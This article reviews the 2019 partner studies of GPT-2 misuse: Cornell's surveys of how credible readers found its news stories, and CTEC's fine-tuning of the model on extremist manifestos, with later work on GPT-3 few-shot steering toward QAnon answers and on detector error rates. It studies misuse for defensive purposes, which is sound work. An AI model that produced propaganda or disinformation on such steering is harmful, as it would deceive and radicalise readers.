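# The 2019 partner studies of GPT-2 misuse: the credibility of synthetic news and fine-tuning for extremist propaganda

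## GPT-2, its staged release and the outside researchers given early access

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because its staff feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the larger versions one at a time over the next nine months. During that time it gave four outside research groups early access to the unreleased models, and two of them studied misuse directly. A team at Cornell University found that readers often considered GPT-2's news stories credible. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on extremist writing and found that it could then produce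 workable propaganda.

### How GPT-2 produces text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a single task, predicting the next word in a passage from all the words before it. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training material was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Users of the forum site Reddit had linked to these pages, and OpenAI kept only links with at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until those predictions fit the text better. To write with the finished model, a program picks one of the likelier next words, adds it to the passage, and repeats. No step in this process checks facts, and a fluent false sentence can be as probable as a true one.

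OpenAI showcased GPT-2 with a prompt (the opening text that a user supplies) written as a news report about scientists discovering a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reproduces the continuation. GPT-2 kept up the reporter's tone and described the unicorns as four-horned. It also added a name for the species, "Ovid's Unicorn", and an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, neither of which was in the prompt.

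OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen its samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. About half of the attempts were reasonable on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Some outputs repeated themselves or changed topic for no reason, and occasionally one described a fire burning under water. Anyone generating text from a prompt alone therefore needed someone to select the good outputs, unless the audience would tolerate the bad ones.

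Fine-tuning gives more control than prompting. It means training the finished model further on a small, chosen set of texts so that it writes like them. In OpenAI's example, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews could write a review for a given star rating and product category. Unlike a prompt, which steers one output, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and so affects everything it writes afterwards. This matters for misuse because anyone who can download the parameters can fine-tune them on whatever they like, without asking the developer.

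### The feared misuse and the release dates

The February announcement listed four malicious uses that OpenAI could foresee: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick the recipient into handing over passwords or money). None of these was new in 2019, but OpenAI expected their cost to fall. A propagandist who had needed a team of paid writers might need only a computer and someone to operate it. OpenAI's staff did not know how large this effect would be.

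OpenAI therefore published the smallest model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also conceded that some other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work. Shevlane points out that this looked at first like a partial release, with the larger models simply withheld. OpenAI did not describe it as a "staged release" until May, meaning that a developer publishes a family of models gradually and studies the effects after each step.

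The release months below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release. Sizes are parameter counts in millions (M) or billions (B). Early documents give slightly different counts, which still appear in the literature.

| Model | Other labels for the same model | Public release |
|---|---|---|
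| 124M | 117M | February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M | August 2019 |
| 1.5B | 1558M | November 2019 |

In May OpenAI also published texts from all four models, roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Outsiders could therefore study the output of the two largest models months before they could run them, but they could not choose the prompts or fine-tune them.

### The four partners

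Researchers needed access to the models themselves for that kind of work. In its May update, OpenAI announced that it was sharing the 774M and 1.5B models with partners, and in August it named four of them. Some received the model under a legal agreement, some received a secure interface for generating text, and some received both.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain carried out Cornell's study of how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a language model. CTEC studied how terrorists and extremists online could misuse GPT-2, and had fine-tuning in mind from the start. In CTEC's notice of the partnership, its researcher Alex Newhouse said the group was investigating how extreme actors might fine-tune language models to scale up their information operations, public relations and radicalization.

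The University of Oregon was to develop a series of "bias probes", inputs that reveal a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output, on subjects ranging from race and gender to conspiracy theories. The University of Texas at Austin was to study how well statistical methods can detect text from GPT-2 models fine-tuned on specialised subjects, and how well a detector made for one language model works on another.

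The November version of OpenAI's report included findings from Cornell and CTEC but not from Oregon or Texas. The report's section on bias is based on OpenAI's in-house tests, and the Oregon group appears to have published no results of its own from the partnership.

The Texas case is less clear. In *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the university's Applied Research Laboratories, studied a question very close to the one OpenAI had announced. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific abstracts and found that a detector trained on physics could catch fake biomedical text well after learning from a few hundred labelled biomedical examples. However, they do not mention a partnership with OpenAI, and they used the 355M model, which anyone had been able to download since May 2019. The connection is one co-author, Ravi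 Srinivasan, whom OpenAI thanked in its report for comments. Even if the paper did come from the partnership, it covers only part of the original question, since the team varied the subject matter but not the type of model.

### The terms of access

Solaiman and colleagues print a summary of the agreement that partners signed. It describes a generic version. OpenAI negotiated at length with each prospective partner, so the individual contracts may have differed in detail. The main terms were these:

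- The partner could use the model only for approved uses, which an exhibit to each contract set out for that partner. The licence covered internal research on language processing. It ruled out commercial use and passing the model to third parties, and the partner needed permission to publish any derivative work.
- Every four weeks the partner had to update OpenAI on its research. At the end of the evaluation period it owed a written report on its work and any key discoveries.
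- The partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.
- Publication required OpenAI's prior written approval, which OpenAI could withhold on safety grounds alone.
- OpenAI guaranteed only that it held the rights to the model, and its liability was narrowly limited. The partner's liability was unlimited.
- The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period. It ended sooner if a partner or OpenAI left a serious breach unrepaired for 30 days after written notice, and either side could also leave on 30 days' notice.

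The rule on derivative works presumably covered fine-tuned models, so CTEC could describe its propaganda models but needed OpenAI's permission to give them to other researchers to check.

The approval clause let OpenAI block a paper only on safety grounds, not because the results embarrassed the company or because it disliked the methods. But the summary provides for no outside arbiter to decide what counts as a safety ground, and nearly any useful detail in a study of misuse could be called one. Kreps, McCain and the three CTEC researchers also co-authored OpenAI's report, so the partners were not fully independent of the company. Still, the report includes their unwelcome findings, and these studies were the obvious ones to block if OpenAI had wanted to hide evidence that GPT-2 could be misused.

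Shevlane criticizes how OpenAI chose who got early access. OpenAI set the terms, its staff had to approve the research, and the August post named only four groups. Everyone else in the field had to wait for the public release. Many AI researchers resented this because they considered a model's safety a research question for them to answer. A postdoctoral researcher whom Shevlane interviewed argued that people understand a model's good and bad uses only once many of them can experiment with it. A doctoral student at Berkeley broadly agreed, but noted that by the time open access has shown that a model is dangerous, it is too late to withhold it.

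Restricted access avoids that problem, but it means very few people examine the model. It also let OpenAI choose people whom an open release to machine learning researchers might not have reached. Another of Shevlane's interviewees thought that AI specialists could help a lot with detection, but that they had no idea how someone might use a model to topple a government. That is a reasonable argument for including people who study disinformation and terrorism, though it does not explain why there should be so few of them.

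### Capability and added risk

A misuse study can test whether a model can do something harmful, and whether it does so better than a model that is already public. A developer deciding whether to publish the next larger model most needs to know its added risk, which is the harm its release would make possible beyond what public models already allow.

A model can be capable of misuse without its release adding much risk, as fake product reviews show. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by David Adelani and others, who fine-tuned the smallest model, 124M, to write Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Showing that the 1.5B model can do this too would give a developer almost no help in deciding whether to release it, because a would-be fraudster can already use the 124M model. The larger model adds risk only if its reviews fool more people, take less work to produce, or escape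 detectors that catch the smaller model's.

A researcher can show a capability with one model and some standard of success, but measuring added risk requires at least two models, tested with the same prompts, the same way of selecting outputs and comparable readers. Selection is the easiest of these to get wrong. If a person picks the best of twenty stories from each model, a small model that succeeds once in twenty tries may look as good as a large one that succeeds half the time. The larger model then saves labour, but readers' ratings of the chosen stories will not show this.

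Another difficulty with staged release is that each public model becomes the baseline for judging the next. The 355M model was the baseline for the 774M model, which was then the baseline for the 1.5B. A series of small steps can add up to a large one without any single release looking risky. OpenAI also did not control the baseline alone, since students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model in August 2019. In its May update, OpenAI had already considered what others could build as well as what was public, and judged that many actors could train something like the 355M model.

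Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially when fine-tuning is involved. They suggest looking at the time and expertise a person needs to produce a given amount of text of a given quality, with and without the model. Even then, the answer can depend on the use. GROVER, a news-generating model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, produced believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training could make it easier to misuse for other purposes.

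In the Cornell study, Kreps and McCain showed readers stories from the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models, so their results bear on the added risk from a larger model as well as on what GPT-2 could do. CTEC compared its fine-tuned models with GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it and with the extremist texts. That comparison can show how fine-tuning changes the model's output, but not how much more an extremist group would gain from a larger model than from a smaller one.

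## Whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports three survey experiments on GPT-2's news writing. Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Kreps paid for the surveys from her personal research funds. In the first two experiments, respondents read either a human-written story or one the researchers had hand-picked from GPT-2's best. The third compared GPT-2's model sizes using unfiltered stories and is mainly relevant to OpenAI's release decisions.

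The paper's abstract draws three conclusions: people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI text from human text, partisanship affects how credible a story seems, and reading the stories hardly changes people's policy views. The first conclusion goes further than the data, because respondents were never asked who wrote the stories. The third is a poor guide to what later models can do.

### The North Korean ship story

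The first experiment used a New York Times article from May 2019. In it, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations warned that the American seizure of a cargo ship, the Wise Honest, could endanger disarmament talks. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences to continue. They generated 20 continuations with each model and kept the three or four most convincing. Each respondent then read either one of these or the original article.

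The researchers recruited about 500 people for each of the three model sizes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After reading the story, respondents rated it as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible, and said whether they would share it on social media.

*Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of Kreps and McCain's Foreign Affairs article, gives the percentages for the 355M model. Of those who read the Times original, 83% found it credible. For the synthetic stories, the figure ranged from 58% to 72%, and OpenAI later cited the 72%. Each group had about 125 readers, so each percentage is uncertain by seven to nine points either way. The 11-point gap between the original and the most credible synthetic story is therefore only just distinguishable from chance, though the 25-point gap for the least credible one is clear.

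Readers were hardly more willing to share the more credible stories. About a quarter of those who read the Times story would have shared it, and the rate for the least credible synthetic story did not differ significantly. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference, but a campaign's stories may not need to be as believable as the Times to spread.

The larger models did better. In a summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues report that readers found the 774M and 1.5B stories as credible as the original, and one of them more credible. The researchers had made the task harder for these models by starting some stories from a single sentence, whereas every 355M story started from two. They also ran the three surveys on different dates. Because of these differences, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came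 from model size.

More than half of the respondents had a college degree, compared with a third of American adults in the 2018 General Social Survey, and about half were Democrats, compared with 32%. A more representative sample might have found GPT-2's stories even more credible. According to the appendix to *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, college graduates in the second experiment were generally less likely than other respondents to find the stories credible, and Democrats were less likely than Republicans to do so.

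### Hand-picking and the real opening sentences

The researchers rejected stories for grammatical mistakes, factual errors and loss of topic. One rejected story began with Kim Jong Un and then changed to a long passage about Easter cakes. The appendix lists two more errors that the researchers say they filtered out. One story made Representative Ted Lieu chairman of a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", and another explained "DPRK" (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea) as the initials of Kim's father. But both errors appear in the stories that the appendix presents as the ones respondents read. In a third 355M story, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations" during preparations for a nuclear test.

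Most readers rated these stories credible anyway. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain write that readers can notice grammatical or factual errors and still conclude that a story is authentic. Some respondents may also have skimmed, since Mechanical Turk pays by the task.

The opening sentences probably also made the synthetic stories more credible. They were taken from the Times, accurate and professionally edited, and respondents rated each story as a whole. The researchers could have measured this effect by showing one group the real opening followed by deliberately bad text. Without such a group, it is unclear how much of the 72% credibility figure was due to GPT-2's text.

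Both choices make sense for the kind of campaign Kreps and McCain had in mind, in which people would write the opening, which contains the lie, and GPT-2 would write a plausible body. Majalla's reprint explains that the public model could not produce coherent text consistently, so a real campaign would also have to discard the nonsense by hand. That is a fair defence of selecting stories by hand if the campaign has staff who read English well. The selection also limits what the percentages can show, because they describe only the top three of twenty stories, and somebody had to read all twenty to choose them.

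Later models' output needs less of this reading. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, to write 18 articles on themes from real Iranian and Russian campaigns. Only two failed to make the intended point. Dropping articles that miss the point is a looser standard than picking the best few, but the difference from GPT-2 is still large.

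A real campaign has since used a similar division of labour. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators planted invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, among ordinary articles copied from other outlets. In September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite the copied articles. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier high level, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators were much less careful than the Cornell researchers had assumed, and published articles that still contained the model's notes on its instructions, including one note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

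### Partisans and the migrant caravans

The first experiment used a story about a North Korean cargo ship, which was unlikely to divide Americans by party. For the second, the researchers chose a more divisive subject, the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the United States border, and surveyed 1,506 people on Mechanical Turk in September 2019.

The researchers took one article each from the Huffington Post on the left, the Associated Press in the centre and Fox News on the right. Each article had three versions: the original, a GPT-2 story that continued its first sentence, and the same GPT-2 story under a disclaimer. This made nine groups, and each respondent read one version without being told the outlet. All the synthetic text came from the 1.5B model. Two people ranked 20 outputs for quality, and the researchers used the one with the best combined ranking.

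Even these stories had obvious faults. The one that continued the Associated Press article ends with the president of Ukraine holding a meeting, and the one that continued the Fox article brings in Edward Snowden and law enforcement "inside NASA".

Democrats and Republicans each gave their highest ratings to the human-written story that suited their politics. On the four-point credibility scale, Democrats rated the Huffington Post original 3.19 on average and GPT-2's version 2.86. Republicans rated the Fox original 3.35 and GPT-2's version 3.02. Both gaps are 0.33 points, about a third of the distance between "somewhat" and "very" credible.

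That gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, especially among Republicans. Each of the nine groups had about 167 people, including roughly 78 Democrats and 47 Republicans. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.25 points for Democrats and 0.32 for Republicans. The study also used only one GPT-2 story for each outlet, and a different pick from the 20 might have been rated more or less credible.

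### Disclaimers

The disclaimer warned that the article "might contain false or misleading information" that was possibly meant to provoke anger, and told readers not to be fooled. It then listed doctored images, false attributions, statements taken out of context and, finally, AI-generated content. Readers who trusted the story less after seeing the disclaimer may have been reacting to the warning of deceit rather than to the mention of AI.

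The disclaimer lowered credibility for partisans of both sides. In their summary, Kreps and colleagues emphasize that Republicans readily accepted the disclaimer on the Huffington Post story, which did not suit their politics. Democrats also found the Huffington Post story less credible with the disclaimer, but their rating of the Fox story, which was already low, did not fall.

There is little evidence that the two parties respond differently to warnings. The drops are close in size, at 0.35 points for Democrats and 0.47 and 0.31 for Republicans. On the same rough assumptions as before, the margin of error on a difference between the parties' drops is about 0.4 points, several times the differences observed. In the appendix's direct comparison of the parties, which pools the three stories, Democrats were more willing to doubt a GPT-2 story that carried a disclaimer. But that comparison measures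 how credible each party found the stories, and does not test whether the same disclaimer on the same story changed one party's ratings more than the other's.

No human-written story carried a disclaimer. The researchers wanted to know whether a disclaimer could alert readers to AI-generated text, and only the synthetic stories needed one to test that. But this meant they didn't measure how a mistaken warning would affect trust in real news. If the disclaimer had lowered trust in the genuine Associated Press article just as much, it would have made readers more suspicious without helping them tell real news from fake.

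*AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a later review of research on AI-generated material, notes that disclosing AI authorship can lower a news story's credibility even when the story is accurate. This matters more now than it did in 2019, because ordinary newspapers also use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) counts 17,059 articles that detection software flagged as partly or wholly AI-written, and finds that newspapers hardly ever tell their readers. A plain "AI-generated" label would therefore apply to a good deal of honest reporting. The 2019 finding that warnings reduce credibility has held up, but it is a weak argument for labels unless they also help readers tell true stories from false ones.

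### Credibility and detection

The respondents never had to say whether a person or a machine had written their story. The abstract that Kreps and colleagues posted in September 2020 nevertheless called the first experiment a test of "human detection". The journal version more accurately calls it a test of "human perceptions", but still claims that people are largely incapable of telling human and machine text apart.

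Credibility ratings measure whether readers believed a story, not whether they could tell that a machine wrote it. Democrats distrusted a Fox article that a human had written, and a reader could recognize a weather report as machine-written and still believe it. Each respondent also read only one story, so nobody had to tell a human text from a synthetic one. The ratings can still show whether one group trusted its story more than another group did, and in several cases the human text was trusted more. Readers rated the Times story more credible than the 355M stories, and partisans rated their own side's original more credible than the 1.5B version. Later papers sometimes leave out these differences. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, for example, summarizes the Cornell result as readers finding AI-generated news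 equally or more credible, which is true only of the larger models' North Korea stories.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked readers the missing question, whether a person or a machine had written a text. Each participant rated five texts, some by people and some by a model, on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". One of the models was the 1.5B GPT-2. On news articles, participants were right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they identified only 47% of GPT-2's articles as machine-generated. The researchers did not select the best outputs, so the task was probably easier than it would have been with hand-picked stories. "Largely incapable" was therefore an overstatement for GPT-2, though not a gross one.

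The participants whom Clark and colleagues assigned to GPT-3 correctly judged whether a person or the model had written a news story 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Short training sessions raised accuracy across all kinds of text to 55% at best. This was partly because participants focused on the wrong features. Their explanations mentioned spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as content, but those features do little to distinguish a fluent model's writing from a person's. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a similar result. Readers judged articles of about 500 words correctly 52% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as the models grew. Readers correctly judged deliberately bad articles, included as a check, 88% of the time, so they were paying attention.

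More recent studies reach similar conclusions. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had 1,054 people rate news fragments on two separate scales, one for whether a machine had written the text and one for whether it was fake. The Cornell surveys did not separate these questions. Participants did no better than chance on authorship for any of six models, some of them small enough to run on an ordinary computer. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments followed the same split, fewer than 50 concerned human text, which is a small sample for concluding that people rate the two alike. In another study, included in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers did somewhat better than chance, recognizing 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. That is still too inaccurate for a publisher or platform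 to rely on readers to identify machine-written text.

### Persuasion

After reading about the caravans, respondents said whether the United States should increase or reduce immigration and whether they favoured more wall along the Mexican border. Their answers did not depend on which story they had read. Stories did not strengthen respondents' existing views, whether they came from their own side or the other. Kreps and colleagues concluded that sounding credible is not the same as persuading, "at least not on the topics we studied".

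The human-written stories did not change anyone's views either. If articles from Fox and the Huffington Post could not shift opinion on immigration, GPT-2's failure to do so is little evidence about its ability to persuade. The stories were also news reports rather than arguments for a policy, and most Americans had already made up their minds about the wall. The study had no group that read nothing, so it could show whether one story moved people more than another but could not detect a shift common to all nine groups.

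Goldstein and colleagues changed most of these conditions. They surveyed 8,221 Americans and asked whether they agreed with specific claims from foreign propaganda, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the subject, 43.5% among those who had read a GPT-3 article, and 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda. When the researchers improved the prompts and kept the best of three outputs on each topic, agreement with the GPT-3 articles' claims rose to 52.7%.

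These results do not contradict the Cornell finding, since a person can believe that Saudi Arabia will pay for a wall without wanting one. People may come to believe something false about an issue long before they change their position on it. For someone judging the danger of synthetic news, the false belief is often the harm that matters, but Kreps and colleagues did not test for it in the caravan experiment.

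Later research found that AI can change policy views too, even on immigration. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Conversations with four models from 2025 raised support by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with people who had watched an unrelated video. A short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. Tuition is a narrower question than the overall level of immigration, and the researchers measured opinion straight after the conversation, when the effect would be strongest. Even so, the 2019 result can no longer be taken as evidence that AI-written text doesn't change political opinions.

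Part of the difference comes from conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and compared chatting with a model to reading a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and 52% more with another, GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The percentages imply that the written messages alone moved opinion by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Unlike the caravan stories, these messages were written to persuade.

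## Fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist texts

The Cornell researchers used GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it and prompted it with real opening sentences. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at CTEC instead fine-tuned the model on extremist writing. Their study, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* (2019), starts from the premise that an extremist group could turn a general language model into a propaganda tool with little more than a few manifestos.

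The CTEC researchers were worried more about online comments than about fake news. Extremists often try to take over conversations under popular YouTube videos, on Reddit and 4chan, or in Facebook groups. A comment written for that purpose has to respond roughly to the post above it and take the right ideological line, but it doesn't have to be accurate. The researchers imagined that a model able to write such text in bulk could introduce potential recruits to an ideology and signal to existing members by inserting very extreme text into otherwise normal conversations.

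### Four ideologies, fifty outputs each

The team fine-tuned a separate model for each of four ideologies. They used the manifestos of five right-wing attackers for white supremacism, and English translations of several years of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, for jihadism. The anarchist texts included 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy* and a book by Bob Black. The Marxist-Leninist set combined works by Lenin and Mao with a 1988 text from Peru's Shining Path and Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book*, although Gaddafi presented his book as an alternative to both communism and capitalism.

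These collections differ in much more than ideology. One consists of one man's translated speeches. Another is mostly decades-old political philosophy, because the researchers found few modern works by revolutionary Marxist groups. Any difference between the models' outputs could therefore come from the genre, the period or the translator.

The team then generated about 50 texts with each model, all beginning with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They used the last sentence of each continuation as the next prompt until they had four passages, which they joined together. This produced longer texts and showed whether a model kept to its subject. They also generated several dozen texts per model without a prompt. They removed web addresses but don't describe the kind of hand-picking the Cornell team did. Their description of the method omits the size of GPT-2 they used,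 so a reader can't tell whether a smaller, already public model would have done as well.

The opening sentence invites a grievance, which made the task easy for a model trained on manifestos. The researchers could have tested the use they had imagined by giving the models ordinary comments to answer, but the results would probably have been poor. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) concede in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that the fine-tuned GPT-2 always kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto. That may be good enough for signalling to members, but it would look strange to a potential recruit reading the comments under a video.

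### Measuring ideology by counting words

The researchers read the outputs and judged that they divided clearly along ideological lines. The published samples show this less clearly. The anarchist model's excerpt reads like an economics column, citing the World Values Survey and comparing inequality between countries, and never suggests abolishing the state. The jihadist model's excerpt uses the right vocabulary but drifts into an incoherent passage about someone's teeth.

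One output of the right-wing model contradicted the ideology it was fine-tuned on, calling for the destruction of Christianity for several lines before returning to hostility to Islam. The researchers trace this partly to a manifesto in the training data whose author set out common arguments against Christianity to refute them. Training on next-word prediction doesn't distinguish the views an author holds from those the author only describes.

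Since ideology is hard to score directly, the team counted words instead. One measure was tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which picks out words that are common in one document and rare in the others. In its basic form, the score of a term *t* in a document *d* is

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\times\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where tf(*t*,*d*) is the number of times the term occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents, and df(*t*) is the number of documents that contain the term.

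Suppose there are three documents: "the cat chased the mouse", "the dog chased the cat" and "the dog slept". In the first, "the" occurs twice, but all three documents contain it, so its score is 2 × ln(3/3) = 0. "Cat" is in two of the three documents, so its score is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. "Mouse" is only in the first document, so its score is ln(3), or about 1.10, which makes it that document's most distinctive word.

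The researchers listed the ten highest-scoring terms for each ideology. The top terms from ordinary GPT-2 covered a wide range of subjects, while those from each fine-tuned model matched the ideology it was fine-tuned on.

The team also used two methods of topic clustering, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together in them. Latent semantic analysis compresses a table of word counts so that texts with similar vocabulary end up close together. The researchers set it to find four topics, and the outputs formed clear clusters by ideology. Latent Dirichlet allocation treats every text as a mixture of topics, and every topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that with this method, right-wing extremism was the one topic "not immediately apparent".

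Only two of the four ideologies are clearly recognizable in the word lists from this analysis. One topic is Marxist, with words like "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie", and another is jihadist. A third consists almost entirely of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the fourth has "anarchist" alongside "european" and "nation".

All these measures largely ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish a text that argues for a position from one that argues against it or makes no argument. A fifth model, fine-tuned on a historian's writing about the Islamic State, would have been a useful check. If its outputs had clustered with the jihadist ones, the clusters would have reflected subject matter rather than ideology.

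The measures also don't separate new text from copied text. A model that recited al-Baghdadi's speeches word for word would have done extremely well on all of them. The researchers say they limited the training to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training texts too closely, but they report no check for long passages shared with the sources. This matters because the model adds something only if it writes new text. An extremist can already copy and paste a manifesto, and a platform can search for known passages automatically.

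CTEC showed that GPT-2 could pick up the vocabulary of a small collection of texts and mostly keep to it over several linked passages. Because no readers took part, the work did not show whether the results would convince anyone.

Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless write that CTEC had "confirmed" that fine-tuning on narrower datasets tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. The CTEC study in their appendix contains no such result, only a plan for a survey in which extremism experts and other people would try to tell real extremist texts from fake ones. In 2020 McGuffie and Newhouse were still recommending a survey on believability as future work. CTEC may have given OpenAI findings that it never published, or OpenAI may have overinterpreted CTEC's detection test, in which software mistook most of the fine-tuned text for human writing. Without published data, the claim is not good evidence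 about human readers.

### Grover and the argument from a few flags

For the detection test, CTEC used the browser version of Grover, a news-writing model that also works as a detector. It had not been trained on text from CTEC's models. In a small sample, Grover caught far fewer texts from the fine-tuned models than from ordinary GPT-2, but it labelled almost all the human text correctly. Newhouse and colleagues concluded that detecting fake extremist text in real time was still unrealistic, though they noted that Grover improves quickly when trained on even a few of a model's outputs.

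They also argued that Grover could be useful even if it missed nearly all machine-written text, as long as it almost never mislabeled human text. If it then flagged even 1% or 2% of a network's posts as machine-written, that would justify suspicion that the network is using a language model.

Whether this works depends on what "almost never" means. Suppose a network publishes 1,000 machine-written posts and the detector flags 2% of them, or 20. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human posts, 1,000 human posts would produce about 1 flag, so 20 would be very strong evidence of machine text. At an error rate of 1%, they would produce about 10, and only about one innocent network in 300 would get 20 or more by chance. But a platform that checked 10,000 innocent networks of this size would still wrongly suspect about 30 of them. If the detector also caught only 1% of machine text, the number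 of flags couldn't distinguish a machine-written network from a human one.

"Near-100% accuracy" could describe a detector that mislabels 1% of human texts as synthetic or one that mislabels 0.1%. Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence requires about 300 human texts classified without a mistake, and ruling out 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Detection is harder still in real networks. If only 100 of the 1,000 posts are machine-written, the detector finds about 2 of them and adds 1 false flag at the lower error rate, which is too few to be strong evidence. False flags also tend to come in groups, because members of an extremist community repeat the same slogans and quote the same texts. A detector that mistakes one such post for machine writing will probably mistake the others too. CTEC's argument is a reasonable basis for examining a network more closely, provided somebody has first measured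 the detector's error rate on genuine posts from that community.

### GPT-3 and prompts in place of training

Fine-tuning GPT-2 took hours and required a collection of source texts, and a model trained on white supremacist writing could not easily produce jihadist writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online service in 2020, removed most of this work. McGuffie and Newhouse found that they could steer its output by putting a few examples in the prompt.

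In one test, the researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret satanic elite. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave neutral answers, including that there was no evidence that the anonymous "Q" was a military intelligence official. The researchers then asked the same questions after giving it three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's viewpoint. This time GPT-3 said that Q was such an official, and its other answers also followed the conspiracy theory. GPT-3 could also continue threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, writing posts for several users with different opinions. These threads were much closer to the online conversations that CTEC had worried about in 2019 than the GPT-2 manifestos were.

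McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt rather than picking the best of a large batch. They again tested no readers, and they did not run GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same prompts. Their conclusion that GPT-3 was a significant improvement over GPT-2 is plausible, but it depends on their own reading of the outputs.

They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 without them. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher built something close to such a copy by fine-tuning a language model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, then used a bot to publish tens of thousands of the model's posts there. According to Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, human users took a long time to understand why the board had suddenly become popular. This is the closest to a field test of CTEC's 2019 scenario, but it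 shows only that the posts blended in, not that they radicalized anyone.

### Experts and synthetic extremist text

Stéphane Baele, who studies extremist communication, also helped run a survey much like the one CTEC had planned. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) tested fake paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and fake posts in the style of incel forums, where men blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. The respondents were academics who had published research on this kind of language.

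*Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, an earlier guide to the work from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives some of the results. The experts first had to identify genuine Islamic State text without knowing that a model had written some of the samples. They attributed the fake paragraphs to the Islamic State in 87% of their judgments and the real ones in 86%. When they knew that some texts were synthetic, they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

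Producing these texts still took human work. The researchers fine-tuned a model and generated thousands of outputs, many of which were obviously not credible. Most of the rest needed small corrections by someone who knew the group's jargon, and only a small minority were highly credible unedited. Longer texts needed more correction, so testing single paragraphs and forum posts favored the model. The survey therefore supports the concern that a group with a competent editor could publish much more, because correcting a paragraph is usually quicker than writing one, but it does not support the broader fear of automatic mass propaganda.

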